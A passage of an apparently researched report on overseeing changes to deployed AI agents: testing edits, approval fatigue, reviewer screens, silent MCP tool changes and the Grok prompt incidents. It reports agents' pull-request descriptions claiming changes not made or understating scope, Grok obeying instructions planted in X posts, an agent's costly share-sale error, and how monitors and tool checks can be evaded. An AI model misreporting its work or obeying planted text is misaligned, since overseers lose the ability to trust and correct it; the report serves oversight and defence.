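Their data also include an edit that a reader would probably have approved, but after which success fell from 56.4% to 50.6%. The agent's developers had renamed the command for submitting finished work and clarified that the agent must finish all reading, editing and testing before using it. Another revision, which also changed how the agent issued commands, raised success from 37.8% to 62.4%, but results got worse in 12 of the 60 groups of tests.

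Some of this may be due to chance. If each figure comes from a single pass through the 500 problems, a fall of 5.8 points is within the widest range that Bjarnason and colleagues saw between identical runs. Muse and colleagues also counted a group as worse if its failure rate rose at all, and some groups had only five tests. If the old version had passed every test in a group, the new one could not do better. Still, a team that looked only at the second revision's overall score would have had no reason to check for losses.

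A team can test edits to the software around the model by replaying old runs. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a method that records every model reply, tool call and routing decision in a run. A developer then replays most of the run from the record and runs selected parts live with new code. In one of the paper's examples, an agent misread a request to sell about $1,000 of shares and sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. Replaying the model's mistaken order shows whether a new limit on the trading tool would block it.

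Chawla and Koul built six such incidents with simulated models. Their tests failed the unguarded code and passed the corrected code in all six. They then made 192 small alterations to the corrected tools, and the tests caught 51. Most of the other alterations made no difference to the recorded input, and none let the recorded harmful action through. A baseline that replayed everything caught none of the 192, because it never ran the altered tools.

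Testing with recorded model replies suits a change to a refund limit or an approval check. It reveals little about the effect of rewritten instructions, since the replies were recorded under the old ones. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method from BMW and Amazon Web Services, in which developers write the model's replies in advance and check that the agent calls the right tools. With either method, the builder still has to run the model to learn how it will respond to new instructions.

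### What tests leave out

A test covers only what somebody thought to include. Kohl and colleagues repeat an old software engineering maxim that testing can show the presence of errors but not their absence. The five practitioners interviewed for *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026) said that real users kept bringing up cases nobody had anticipated, and that their own test sets were often informal.

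Lee and Kahng built a tool that suggests ambiguous requests, asks the builder to explain what went wrong, and adds similar cases to the test set. In a study of 16 people, participants produced larger test sets and more detailed instructions with it than with a simpler tool. That should reduce the gaps, though the study did not examine their agents in everyday use.

Graders can also be wrong. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" because it found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test's author had expected. An airline might well agree with the failing grade, so the grade depends on whose interests the grader's author considered.

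Random grading errors make small regressions harder to detect. If a grader misjudges 5% of successes and 5% of failures, a real fall from 80% to 77% looks like a fall from 77% to 74.3%. Detecting it takes about 3,960 independent runs per version, instead of 2,940 with perfect grading. Where possible, the grader should check a fact, such as whether the refund is in the payment records. If a model does the grading, people should regularly check a sample of its verdicts.

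Rare harms are the hardest to test for. A team needs about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a problem that occurs in one run out of 10,000. Even then, the test requests have to resemble those that cause the problem.

### Releasing a change gradually

Releasing an edit gradually can expose some of these problems in real use. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 conversations a day and an edit causes harm in one out of 1,000. Releasing the edit to everyone would cause about 10 harmful conversations a day. If only 5% of conversations used the new version, there would be one every two days on average. After six days, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one had occurred, and the expected total would be three instead of 60.

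Six days would also give the pending version 3,000 conversations, about enough to detect a fall in success from 80% to 77%. But a person or a program has to score those conversations, because users don't always complain when the agent fails. The product should assign conversations or users to the two versions at random, because if volunteers get the new version, a difference in results may come from who volunteered rather than from the change.

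The company also has to record which version handled each conversation and avoid overlapping releases. Anthropic had three changes in progress that affected different users at different times. Together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline, and Anthropic at first had trouble telling the complaints from ordinary variation in feedback.

A gradual release needs a stopping rule as well as a schedule. The shop could return to the previous version after any wrong payment above 500 euros, or if complaints per conversation double. It should keep monitoring the agent after everyone has the new version. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, recommends tracking behaviour over time because an agent that passed its tests can get worse later.

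### Where tests belong in the four views

Companies that approve every version should show reviewers how many times the tests were run and which tasks got worse, since an average can hide both random variation and declines on particular tasks. "All tests passed" is weak evidence if the team ran 30 tasks only once each.

Automatic tests are especially useful to companies that require approval only for changes that widen an agent's reach or power. The tests can check every rewritten sentence without taking a reviewer's time, and the company can send an edit to a person only if the results fall below the threshold. The builder shouldn't be able to remove a failing test without approval, because they could then avoid the check by deleting the test in the same edit.

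The case for relying on tests is strongest when an edit has a large effect on behaviour that the team has thought to check. It is weaker for drops of a few points, which take thousands of runs to detect, and for rare harms. Rare harms are a good reason to control the agent's actions directly, because a payment limit works even when the mistake never appeared in testing. Replaying past incidents takes little effort and can confirm that such a limit still works after an edit.

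A fair contest between readers and tests would start with several hundred real edits, some of them harmful. Reviewers would read each edit and decide whether to approve it. A separate team would write tests for the same agents without seeing the edits. Researchers would then establish the true effect of each edit with many runs on a fresh sample of real requests. The main result would be

harmful edits that readers approved but tests caught ÷ all harmful edits that readers approved.

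If this share were close to one and the tests blocked few harmless edits, companies could stop asking people to judge wording. If it were low, they would need to improve their tests before relying on them. The researchers should also calculate the share of harmful edits that readers caught but the tests missed, to see whether reading still adds anything.

Companies could provide some of the evidence sooner. Anthropic advises teams to compare the number of regressions their tests catch with the number found only after release. If many companies published both figures by type of edit, others could see where tests most often miss regressions.

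## What approvers are told and how carefully they look

Reviewers who have to approve every version may stop reading closely, but if only some changes need approval, small, harmful edits such as the shop's new refund instruction can go unreviewed. Which problem is bigger depends on how much less closely reviewers read under a heavy load and how many harmful edits would skip review.

### What repetition does to attention

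Most measurements of how carefully approvers look come from people who approve an agent's individual actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most requests are safe and a careful person would approve those too, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

In a test by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command among ordinary requests, and only 13.6% stopped it. About 17% stopped it when it came early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this approval fatigue as a reason to replace prompts with automated checks.

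Fatigue explains only part of the failure, since about five out of six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them. Anthropic published the result to support making its automated check the default.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share may be higher because people tend to overstate how careful they are.

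Reducing the number of requests doesn't necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group decided on every action. A second group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, which cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9.

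People who set rules stopped about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with about 60% for people who decided on every action. The rule-setters had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. In a third group, a model handled routine actions and left people with ten prompts. People in this group approved 46% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% for those who saw all 18 prompts.

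Setting a rule may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan didn't test this. Yan added people to the group with rules after random assignment had ended. Eighteen prompts may also be too few to cause the fatigue Anthropic saw after 50.

The disagreement comes down to three quantities. Let *c*₁ be the share of harmful edits a reviewer catches when reviewing everything, *c*₂ the share caught among selected edits, and *s* the share of all harmful edits that the selection includes. Selective review catches more harmful edits if

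*s* × *c*₂ > *c*₁.

If a tired reviewer checking every edit caught 5% of the harmful ones, and a fresh reviewer checking only selected edits caught 17% of the harmful ones they saw, selective review would catch more overall as long as the selection included more than 29% of the harmful edits. If the rates were 40% and 60%, the selection would have to include more than two-thirds of them. If a lighter load didn't improve the reviewer's judgment at all, selective review could never catch more.

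### From approving actions to approving versions

A person reviewing a pending version usually has more time than someone interrupted by a prompt, and judges a whole proposal, which may help them notice dangers. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of single requests. But people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the higher rate doesn't show that they notice more dangers.

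Reviewers may also be selective without being told to. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully than other requests. A reviewer who must approve every version will probably do the same, studying a new email tool but skimming a reworded instruction. The company would then have the weakness of selective review without knowing it.

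Code review in software teams resembles the review of a pending version. A developer proposes a change in a pull request, and colleagues can comment before it is merged into the project. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which pull requests written with AI were merged faster and received fewer comments and reviews than those written by people alone. Reviewers may have paid less attention, or the changes may have been simpler.

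Changes to instruction files seem to get very little discussion. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) looked at the standing instructions for coding agents in 100 popular open-source projects. Of the 383 pull requests it found that changed these files, 17 had substantive discussion of the file, and two had discussion of a problem with it. Some reviewers may have read the change carefully and had nothing to say.

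None of these studies measures how many faults reviewers miss as changes get larger or more frequent, so a company can't use them to set a weekly limit on reviews. It would have to measure its own reviewers.

### What approvers see

Better information can improve approvals considerably. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 approval requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send it to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are allowed, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what is in the file.

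Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool, file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The same, plus the user's restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

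Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Arranging them around the consequence may have helped further, but the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of those screens.

These volunteers judged actions rather than changes to an agent, and they saw unsafe requests far more often than a real approver would. But the pending version of the benefits assistant has a similar problem, because access to the payroll folder is much more dangerous when combined with the email tool. A review screen could show the consequence directly: "This version can read everyone's salary and send email outside the company."

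Without such a statement, an approver may have nothing useful to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review was a factor in 105 of 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave them too little information, for example by showing a routine-looking command to run a script but not what the script would do. An approver who sees only "Instructions updated" also can't tell what the change would do.

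### What builders write about their changes

Builders have often explained very little about their changes. In *Prompting in the Wild*, Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024) studied 1,262 changes to prompts in 243 public software projects, up to August 2024. Developers had saved these changes in 931 commits, or sets of edits with a message attached. Only 204 messages (21.9%) mentioned the prompt, and 142 of those were as general as "Update prompts" or "Tweak prompts". That leaves 62 commits, about one in 15, with a specific explanation.

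Many of the commits also changed ordinary code, so a developer may have described the code change in the commit message and treated the prompt change as a detail. A reviewer who relied on the message would still have missed the prompt change.

The researchers confirmed that 15 of the changes introduced inconsistencies, including eight contradictions. One prompt included an instruction to write chapters that were "not short" and, later, the instruction "Keep it short!" In another, a developer changed "Buy some movies" to "Watch some movies" but left a tag that marked the action as a purchase. Even a one-word edit can therefore introduce an inconsistency, which is a reason to review small changes. But at this rate a reviewer would read about 84 changes for each inconsistency. The true rate of inconsistencies may be higher, because the researchers checked only changes that a model had selected.

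Of 101 projects with documented prompt changes, only seven had usable tests or example inputs for checking whether a change worked. The change had its intended effect in four of the seven, no effect in two and an unintended effect in one.

This is now history, and it concerns prompts inside software rather than workplace agents. Studies from 2026 cover the instruction files of coding agents, but not all of them have results yet:

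| Study | Status | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| dos Santos and colleagues | Finished | 24 of 100 files had never changed since their creation, although work on every one of those projects continued. |
| Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* | Counts finished; effects on developers not yet studied | 58% of 6,145 public configuration files had only one commit. Fewer than 1% declared permissions, though the method for detecting these was fragile. |
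| Voria, Cannavale and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?* | Planned | The researchers will classify changes to instruction files and compare them with the quality of the code that agents write afterwards. |

Voria and colleagues also summarise finished work on 2,303 instruction files, which found that developers actively maintain the files through small edits. This seems to conflict with Madatha's count, but Madatha included obscure projects, and the typical file was only four months old. Reviewers at a company will therefore see a stream of small edits to some agents, while other agents will keep old instructions that nobody has looked at since the first release.

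A useful change message gives the reviewer a claim to check. It should cover the intended effect, any new powers, the tests and the way to undo the change. For the refund edit, the builder might write:

- **Intended effect:** Employees should see fewer obvious refund cases. The agent should still check for earlier refunds.
- **New powers:** No new tools or data. The agent, instead of a fixed limit, now decides which refunds above 100 euros an employee sees.
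- **Tests:** 20 runs per request on both versions. With a late parcel worth 120 euros, the new version escalated 11 times for a polite customer and 4 times for an angry one.
- **How to undo it:** Restore the previous version. The shop can't easily recover refunds that the agent has already paid.

Most managers would reject the edit after reading this message. A builder who has to write it might never submit the edit, which could be the greatest benefit of requiring a message. The reviewer should still compare the message with the changes, since the builder may have left something out, by accident or on purpose.

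A record of reasons also helps later reviewers. If nobody records why a strange sentence is in a prompt, the next builder may delete it as clutter. *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts* (2025) found tools that show two prompts side by side, but none that helped developers recall why a prompt was designed as it was or trace a behaviour to one part of a change.

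### What an AI-written summary adds or leaves out

A model can write a commit message for every edit, however small. In *LLM-Enhanced Commit Message Generation via Issue Information* (2026), two evaluators rated AI-written messages higher than human-written ones. But giving the model more background sometimes led it to add unrelated details or overlook important changes.

Serious errors seem uncommon in descriptions of code changes. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) checked 23,247 descriptions written by five coding agents and classed 1.7% as badly mismatched with the code, ranging from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. The detector found only about 55% of the mismatches in a hand-checked sample. It relied on rough signs, such as a description mentioning tests when no test file had changed, so it would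 miss many subtle errors.

People examined a smaller set of flawed descriptions and found that 45.4% claimed changes the agent had not made, and 22.0% understated the scope of the change. Understatement is probably more dangerous, because an approver who checks for the described changes will notice if one is missing but won't know to look for a change that the summary leaves out.

Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, found that agents described single commits slightly better than people did, but summarised whole pull requests slightly worse. The differences were small, but an approver mainly needs the summary of the whole pull request.

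Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, tested whether a model's summaries of code reflect small changes in behaviour. They made 150 altered versions of 50 human-written programs and had a model explain the original and altered versions separately. People could identify the alteration from the two explanations in 49.3% of cases with GPT-4 and 85.3% with GPT-5.2. In one example from a related test, GPT-4 wrote that an altered function returned the smallest element, when it actually returned the last one.

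A review tool can show the model both versions at once, which should make the task easier. But the effect of an instruction, unlike that of code, depends on the model that follows it. There seem to be no published measurements of how accurate summaries of changed agent instructions are. A summary of the refund edit might read "Gives the agent more flexibility in handling refunds", which is true but omits the removal of the 100-euro limit.

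The safest arrangement is for ordinary software to list the changes to tools, data, accounts and audience, and for a model to summarise only the changes in wording. Each sentence of the summary should appear beside the old and new text it describes. The model reads the builder's text, so a malicious builder could plant an instruction there to call the edit a spelling correction.

Models can also search for problems, as Anthropic's reviewer did with a known bug. Dos Santos and colleagues' automated check reported conflicting instructions in 28 files, and 16 of those files actually had them. Its results are useful as a list of places to look, but too unreliable for rejecting changes automatically.

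### Why the builder should not approve the change

Builders know what they meant, so they may not notice that a sentence can mean something else. They have also usually tested the agent on the requests they had in mind when they wrote the edit. A colleague who has only the text and the test results is closer to the model's position, since neither has access to the builder's intentions. Separate approval also protects against stolen accounts, as Microsoft describes.

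None of the experiments above compares independent reviewers with builders who check their own edits, so the size of the benefit from independent review is unknown. It also depends on who the reviewer is. An IT administrator can judge the benefits assistant's email tool but may not recognise bad advice about parental leave. An HR adviser could recognise it but might hesitate to reject an edit by their own manager. The company could send each part of an edit to someone who understands it, and let reviewers refuse edits without having to justify the delay.

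If an AI tool drafts the edit, the person who requested it is still the builder. A summary of the edit from the same tool isn't an independent check, because a misunderstanding that led to a bad edit could reappear in the summary.

### How much attention each view requires

Requiring approval for every version is the most demanding policy for reviewers. It is easiest to justify when there are few edits, the approval screen states their consequences, and the company occasionally tests whether reviewers catch mistakes. If the log shows only approvals, the builders may be doing excellent work, or nobody may be reading the changes.

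Selective approval can make better use of reviewers' attention, but only if the rule flags most of the harmful edits and reviewers use the time they save. A rule based on permissions would miss most of the small inconsistencies that Tafreshipour and colleagues found. Tests could catch some of these without adding to the reviewer's work, but somebody has to read the results rather than just check that the tests passed.

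Approval fatigue most affects controls on actions, because one agent can produce more requests in a day than it has new versions in a year. These controls work better when software blocks actions that are never acceptable and people review only the uncertain cases, with enough context to judge them.

Companies could measure all three quantities in the formula by planting harmful edits among real ones, with a safeguard that keeps the planted edits from going live. They would randomly assign reviewers to receive either five or 50 edits a week, then record how many planted edits each group caught and how many harmless ones it rejected. Detecting a difference between catch rates of 60% and 40% would take about 95 independent decisions on planted edits per group. Companies would also count how many planted edits their selective rule would have sent for review.

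The same trial could compare screens with and without an AI-written summary, including some summaries that leave out the planted change. If reviewers caught fewer harmful edits with a summary than without one, the company would know they were reading the summary instead of the edit.

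## Changes that take effect without a pending version

Suppose a reviewer approves a version of the shop's refund agent with the instruction "Escalate refunds above the limit in the refund policy". The policy is a shared document that sets the limit at 100 euros. In December, someone in sales raises it to 1,000 euros for a holiday promotion. The agent reads the new limit and starts paying 900-euro refunds without asking an employee. Its configuration hasn't changed since the reviewer approved it, so there was no pending version to review.

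An agent can change without a new version when its configuration points to something that changes, such as a tool on another company's server, a memory or a model. In August, for example, Glean moved customers' agents to different models without creating a new version. Someone with enough access can also edit the live version directly.

### Linked documents and memory

Companies link documents to agents so that the agents keep up with changes. The benefits assistant should quote a new leave policy on the day HR publishes it, and reviewing each edit would only delay correct answers. But a document that contains rules for the agent acts as part of its instructions, so anyone who can edit the document can change the agent. A reviewer should therefore ask who can edit each linked document. The shop could move its 100-euro refund limit into the agent's instructions or, better, set it in the refund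 tool.

Strangers can change some of the text an agent reads. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, searches posts on the social network X. Willison describes how, in February 2025, Fabian Stelzer posted instructions there with an invented keyword. When a user's question contained the keyword, Grok answered with a haiku promoting an AI product. In July 2025, people asked a new version of Grok for its surname. It had none, so it searched the web and picked up a joke name, "MechaHitler", from an earlier scandal. xAI then added an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity.

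Memory can turn one person's remark into a standing rule. If an employee tells the refund agent in a Slack channel that a certain supplier's lamps always break, the agent may store this and later refund lamps without asking for a photo. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) mentions a proposal to let a model write its own system prompt from what it learns on the job, so its instructions would keep changing without a builder editing them.

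There seem to be no published measurements of how often edited documents or memories make workplace agents worse. The evidence on tools is much better.

### How often MCP servers change

The public MCP registry is a catalogue where anyone can publish a server under a name that other people's software looks up. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) took a census of the registry in August 2026 and found 21,643 servers, of which 8,900 had more than one published version. For those 8,900, Kraishan compared each version's description, software packages and endpoint (the web address that receives an agent's requests) with the next version's.

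| Change at any point in the server's history | Share of the 8,900 servers |
|---|---|
| Any change in what the server advertised | 51.1% |
| At least one silent change | 40.6% |
| Endpoint moved to a different host | 4.2% (370 servers) |

A silent change alters the meaning or destination but keeps the identifiers the same. Every rewritten description counts, and 36.4% of the servers had one, so many silent changes may just be better wording. The moved endpoints matter more because an agent that used one of those 370 servers could start sending its requests to a different host, and the protocol would not notify anyone.

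Kraishan does not claim that these moves were malicious and thinks most were "surely routine migrations", but a takeover would look the same in the registry. Servers with silent changes also had about three times the odds of a serious finding in an automated security scan, but a manual check confirmed only 56% of the scanner's findings. Kraishan suggests that careless maintenance may explain both the changes and the weaknesses. The scan found no openly malicious tool descriptions in 14,353 servers.

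The census could not cover the tools themselves. The registry does not store or version tool definitions, which give each tool's name, description and accepted inputs, and Kraishan did not run any servers. A server could therefore add a tool that deletes files, or change what an existing tool does, and still count as unchanged.

The headline figure also makes the registry look less stable than it is, because it covers only servers with several versions. About 21% of all 21,643 servers changed. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry for 89 days and found that three-quarters of the servers with enough observations never changed. The most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes. Within 30 days, 11.9% of servers had some change to their registry entry and 3.3% had a change to their description.

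Bharti found that rechecking the 5% of servers with the most past changes would catch only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next. Bharti recommends checking a server whenever its description changes and checking the whole catalogue periodically. A company that uses 20 servers can check all of them every day.

### Tools that change after approval

A tool's definition can change in ways that give an agent more power without breaking existing requests. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives the example of Desktop Commander, an MCP server that runs commands on a computer. In version 0.1.34, its tool accepted a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 also let the agent choose the shell, the program that interprets the command. Every old request still worked, but a company's rule about safe commands might fail in the new shell if it was written for a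 different one.

Ameur and colleagues examined 604 releases of 39 servers from January 2025 to September 2026 and found 580 changes to tools' inputs that left all old requests valid. At least 76 of these added or widened an input that controls something important, such as where data goes. The cases were concentrated in a few servers, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

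Few products would have asked anyone to approve these changes. Ameur and colleagues looked at eight programs that connect to MCP servers or scan them. They could determine how six of them behaved, and none of those six asked for approval again when a tool's inputs widened. The documentation of the other two, Claude Desktop and Cursor, describes no such check.

A tool can also behave differently while its definition and version number stay the same. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, recorded how 59 tools on 16 public servers responded to a fixed set of test calls, then repeated the calls for eleven weeks. Seven tools changed by more than their normal variation, although the recorded version of every server stayed the same:

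- Three weather tools returned new data, as they should.
- A tool that recommends pages of Amazon's cloud documentation drifted gradually, and by day 55 its answers no longer matched the recorded ones at all. Two other tools on the same server did not change.
- Three tools changed the wording of their error messages after the researchers reinstalled the same server versions. The servers accepted a range of versions of a supporting library, so the reinstallation could bring in a different one.

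Chen and colleagues found no sign of malice in any of these. Even a new error message can change what an agent does, because the agent reads it before deciding on its next step.

### How well repeated test calls work

Chen and colleagues built a check on this method, also called ProbeID. It stores a trusted tool's answers to test calls, later sends the same calls to the tool in use, and blocks that tool if its answers differ too much. To test the check, they replaced the tools on four servers with copies that had identical descriptions but sometimes returned wrong values, then had an agent work through 16 tasks.

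| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that returned a wrong value | 93 of 1,476 | 20 of 1,159 |
| Tasks that received a wrong value | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Calls blocked | 0 | 102 |

The check blocked no calls to the genuine tools. The benchmark's score would not have shown the problem, because every task counted as a success with or without the wrong values.

All the wrong values that went undetected came from two tools whose test calls never triggered the altered behaviour. One of them calculates with stored tables of numbers. The automatic test calls specified tables that did not exist, so the genuine tool and the altered copy returned the same error message. More calls of that kind would not have revealed the difference.

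Small changes are also hard to catch. If a change affects 5% of requests, 32 random test calls would reveal a difference about 81% of the time, but ProbeID might still pass the tool because it tolerates small differences. In another experiment, changes of this size got past the full check on 14 of 22 tools. A stricter version caught them but also blocked every legitimate update that changed an answer.

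The results were weaker for tools that had changed by themselves. Chen and colleagues applied a fixed setting with up to 32 calls per tool to their last recordings, and it blocked only three of the seven tools. Three of the four it accepted had one recorded test call each, which was too little to justify a block.

A full check takes up to 512 calls per tool. In the agent experiment, comparing answers exactly gave about the same protection with 32 calls, but exact comparison works best for tools that always give the same answer to the same request. Tools that can make changes need a safe copy for testing, since a test call to the shop's refund tool would pay a refund. Comparing answers will not reveal a tool that responds correctly while sending the data to somebody else.

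### Edits that bypass review: the Grok incidents

On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball salaries or the names of a streaming service. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI said that somebody had changed Grok's system prompt on X at about 3:15 that morning and bypassed the company's review. xAI promised to add checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, publish its system prompts on GitHub, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

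It was the second such incident that year. In February, Grok had briefly ignored sources that accused Musk and President Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that Grok's answers on this subject stayed softer in April, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. Publishing a prompt does not reveal changes to the model or to other software around it.

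The public history became useful in July. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had given Grok new instructions to assume that subjective views from the media are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" views that were well supported. On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic remarks. The published versions show what xAI did next, as Neumann and colleagues document:

| Date | Change in the published prompt |
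|---|---|
| July 9 | xAI removed the line about politically incorrect claims. |
| July 12 | xAI added a similar line, which again allowed politically incorrect answers if they were well substantiated. |
| July 15 | xAI removed a line that permitted vulgarity, and told Grok to rely on its own analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. |

But the published history was incomplete. After deleting lines one by one to find the cause, xAI blamed other instructions, including one describing Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison searched the published prompts and found that this text had never been there. He concluded that publishing prompts manually was inadequate and that each new prompt should be published automatically when it goes live.

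Outsiders can run tests even with an incomplete history of system prompts. According to The Decoder, the *New York Times* asked Grok 41 political questions under system prompts xAI had used at different times and compared the answers.

xAI still publishes Grok prompts, but they may be out of date. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found in November 2025 that xAI regularly released the full text, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta released none for their leading systems. xAI's GitHub page still listed the collection as public in September 2026. However, an undated page from a tracking site, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts by xai-org*, describes the collection as a year old and last updated six months earlier. Either the prompts had not changed for half a year or xAI had stopped publishing the changes. In July, xAI also released the prompt of its coding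 agent, but Willison (2026) notes that the release had no earlier history.

### Remedies and what they cost

**Pinning versions.** A company can install one version of a tool's software and refuse automatic updates, but this also delays security fixes until somebody installs them. The company also has to pin the versions of all supporting libraries, or reinstalling the tool can change it, as happened in Chen and colleagues' study. If another organisation runs the server, the company has no copy of the software to pin.

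**Comparing fingerprints.** A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that software calculates from a text, and even a one-letter edit produces a different code. A company can store the fingerprint of each approved tool definition and compare it with the current one before the agent uses the tool. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes that providers also sign each definition, so that nobody else can alter it, and that users approve every new version. A signature doesn't protect against the provider itself. In the paper's example, a user approves a wallpaper program that later starts uploading financial documents. If the provider changed only the code on its server, the signed definition would still match.

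The fingerprint has to cover a tool's whole definition. One scanner that Ameur and colleagues tested fingerprinted only the description, so it gave no warning when a tool was changed to accept new inputs.

**Asking for approval again.** Ameur and colleagues counted how often different rules would have required a new approval for the existing tools on their 39 servers:

| Rule | New approvals over 21 months | Average per month |
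|---|---|---|
| Ask when anything in the definition changes | 2,004 | 95 |
| Ask when the inputs change | 1,197 | 57 |
| Ask when the new inputs might allow something the old ones did not | 645 | 31 |

Every rule would also have triggered requests for 907 new tools. The true numbers would be higher, because the researchers took at most 20 releases of each server. They warn that even with 645 requests, people may approve changes without looking. The rule with the fewest requests also ignores edits to descriptions, which accounted for most of the 807 requests that it and the middle rule avoided. Some of those edits could matter, because the model uses a tool's description to decide when and how to use it.

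**Holding new actions for an administrator.** When an administrator approves an MCP server for a ChatGPT workspace, ChatGPT keeps a "frozen" copy of its tools and inputs, according to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*. If the server's developer changes them, ChatGPT keeps using the frozen copy until an administrator refreshes it. New actions are then off by default, and the administrator can see how existing ones have changed. Calls can fail if the server no longer matches the frozen copy, and OpenAI does not alert administrators that a review is due.

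Public plugins follow a similar rule. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, the developer jbrodriguez learned that changing a single tool description requires a new submission and review. But the frozen copy contains only definitions. A reply in *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, on OpenAI's developer forum, explains that calls still go to the developer's live server, where the code can change at any time.

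For other apps, OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes a middle setting that turns on new read actions automatically and leaves new write actions off. This saves work, but a read action can still send data out of the company.

If only a release system can change the live version, and it accepts only approved versions, a single employee can't easily make an unapproved change like the one at xAI. Urgent corrections take longer, so the company needs an emergency route, and whoever controls that route can misuse it. A second safeguard is to compare the live configuration with the approved fingerprint every few minutes and alert someone if they differ. This would catch an unapproved edit made at any hour by anyone who could not also change the stored fingerprint.

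### How unreviewed changes affect the four views

Companies that require approval for every version need to decide what counts as a version. If a version includes only the agent's own settings, the approval doesn't cover the refund policy or the tools on somebody else's server. A broader definition would include tool definitions and any linked document that contains rules, so a change to either would create a pending version. Microsoft's update approval could not stop the December change to the refund policy, because nobody submitted an update.

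Ameur and colleagues propose a rule that applies the second view to tools by requiring approval only when a tool's inputs may give the agent more power. It produces about two-thirds fewer approval requests than a full fingerprint, but it would not flag the documentation tool that drifted for 55 days or the new refund limit.

Of the four approaches, only testing can detect a change without knowing where it came from, and only if the company keeps testing after release. A nightly run of the shop's 120-euro and 300-euro requests would reveal the new limit by the next morning. With a weekly run, the change would go unnoticed for three and a half days on average, which is about 35 refunds at ten requests a day above 100 euros.

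Action controls work whatever caused the agent's behavior to change, so a hold on refunds above 100 euros would still apply after the policy document changed. They are weaker when the tool itself has changed, because the person approving "Send report" sees the same request as before and can't tell that the server now sends a second copy elsewhere.

Companies could find out how much of the risk bypasses review by tracking a few dozen agents for a year. Every night, they would save fingerprints of each agent's configuration, tool definitions, linked documents, memory and model, and run the same tests on the live version. When results became worse in repeated runs, staff would restore the changed parts one at a time to find the cause. If restoring them all made no difference, the likely cause would be a provider's server or a model that had changed under the same name. The main result would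 be

harmful changes in behaviour without a pending version ÷ all harmful changes in behaviour.

If the share were around 5%, reviewing pending versions would cover most of the problem, and occasional checks could handle the rest. If it were closer to half, companies would do better to move much of their reviewers' time from approving edits to watching agents that nobody has edited.
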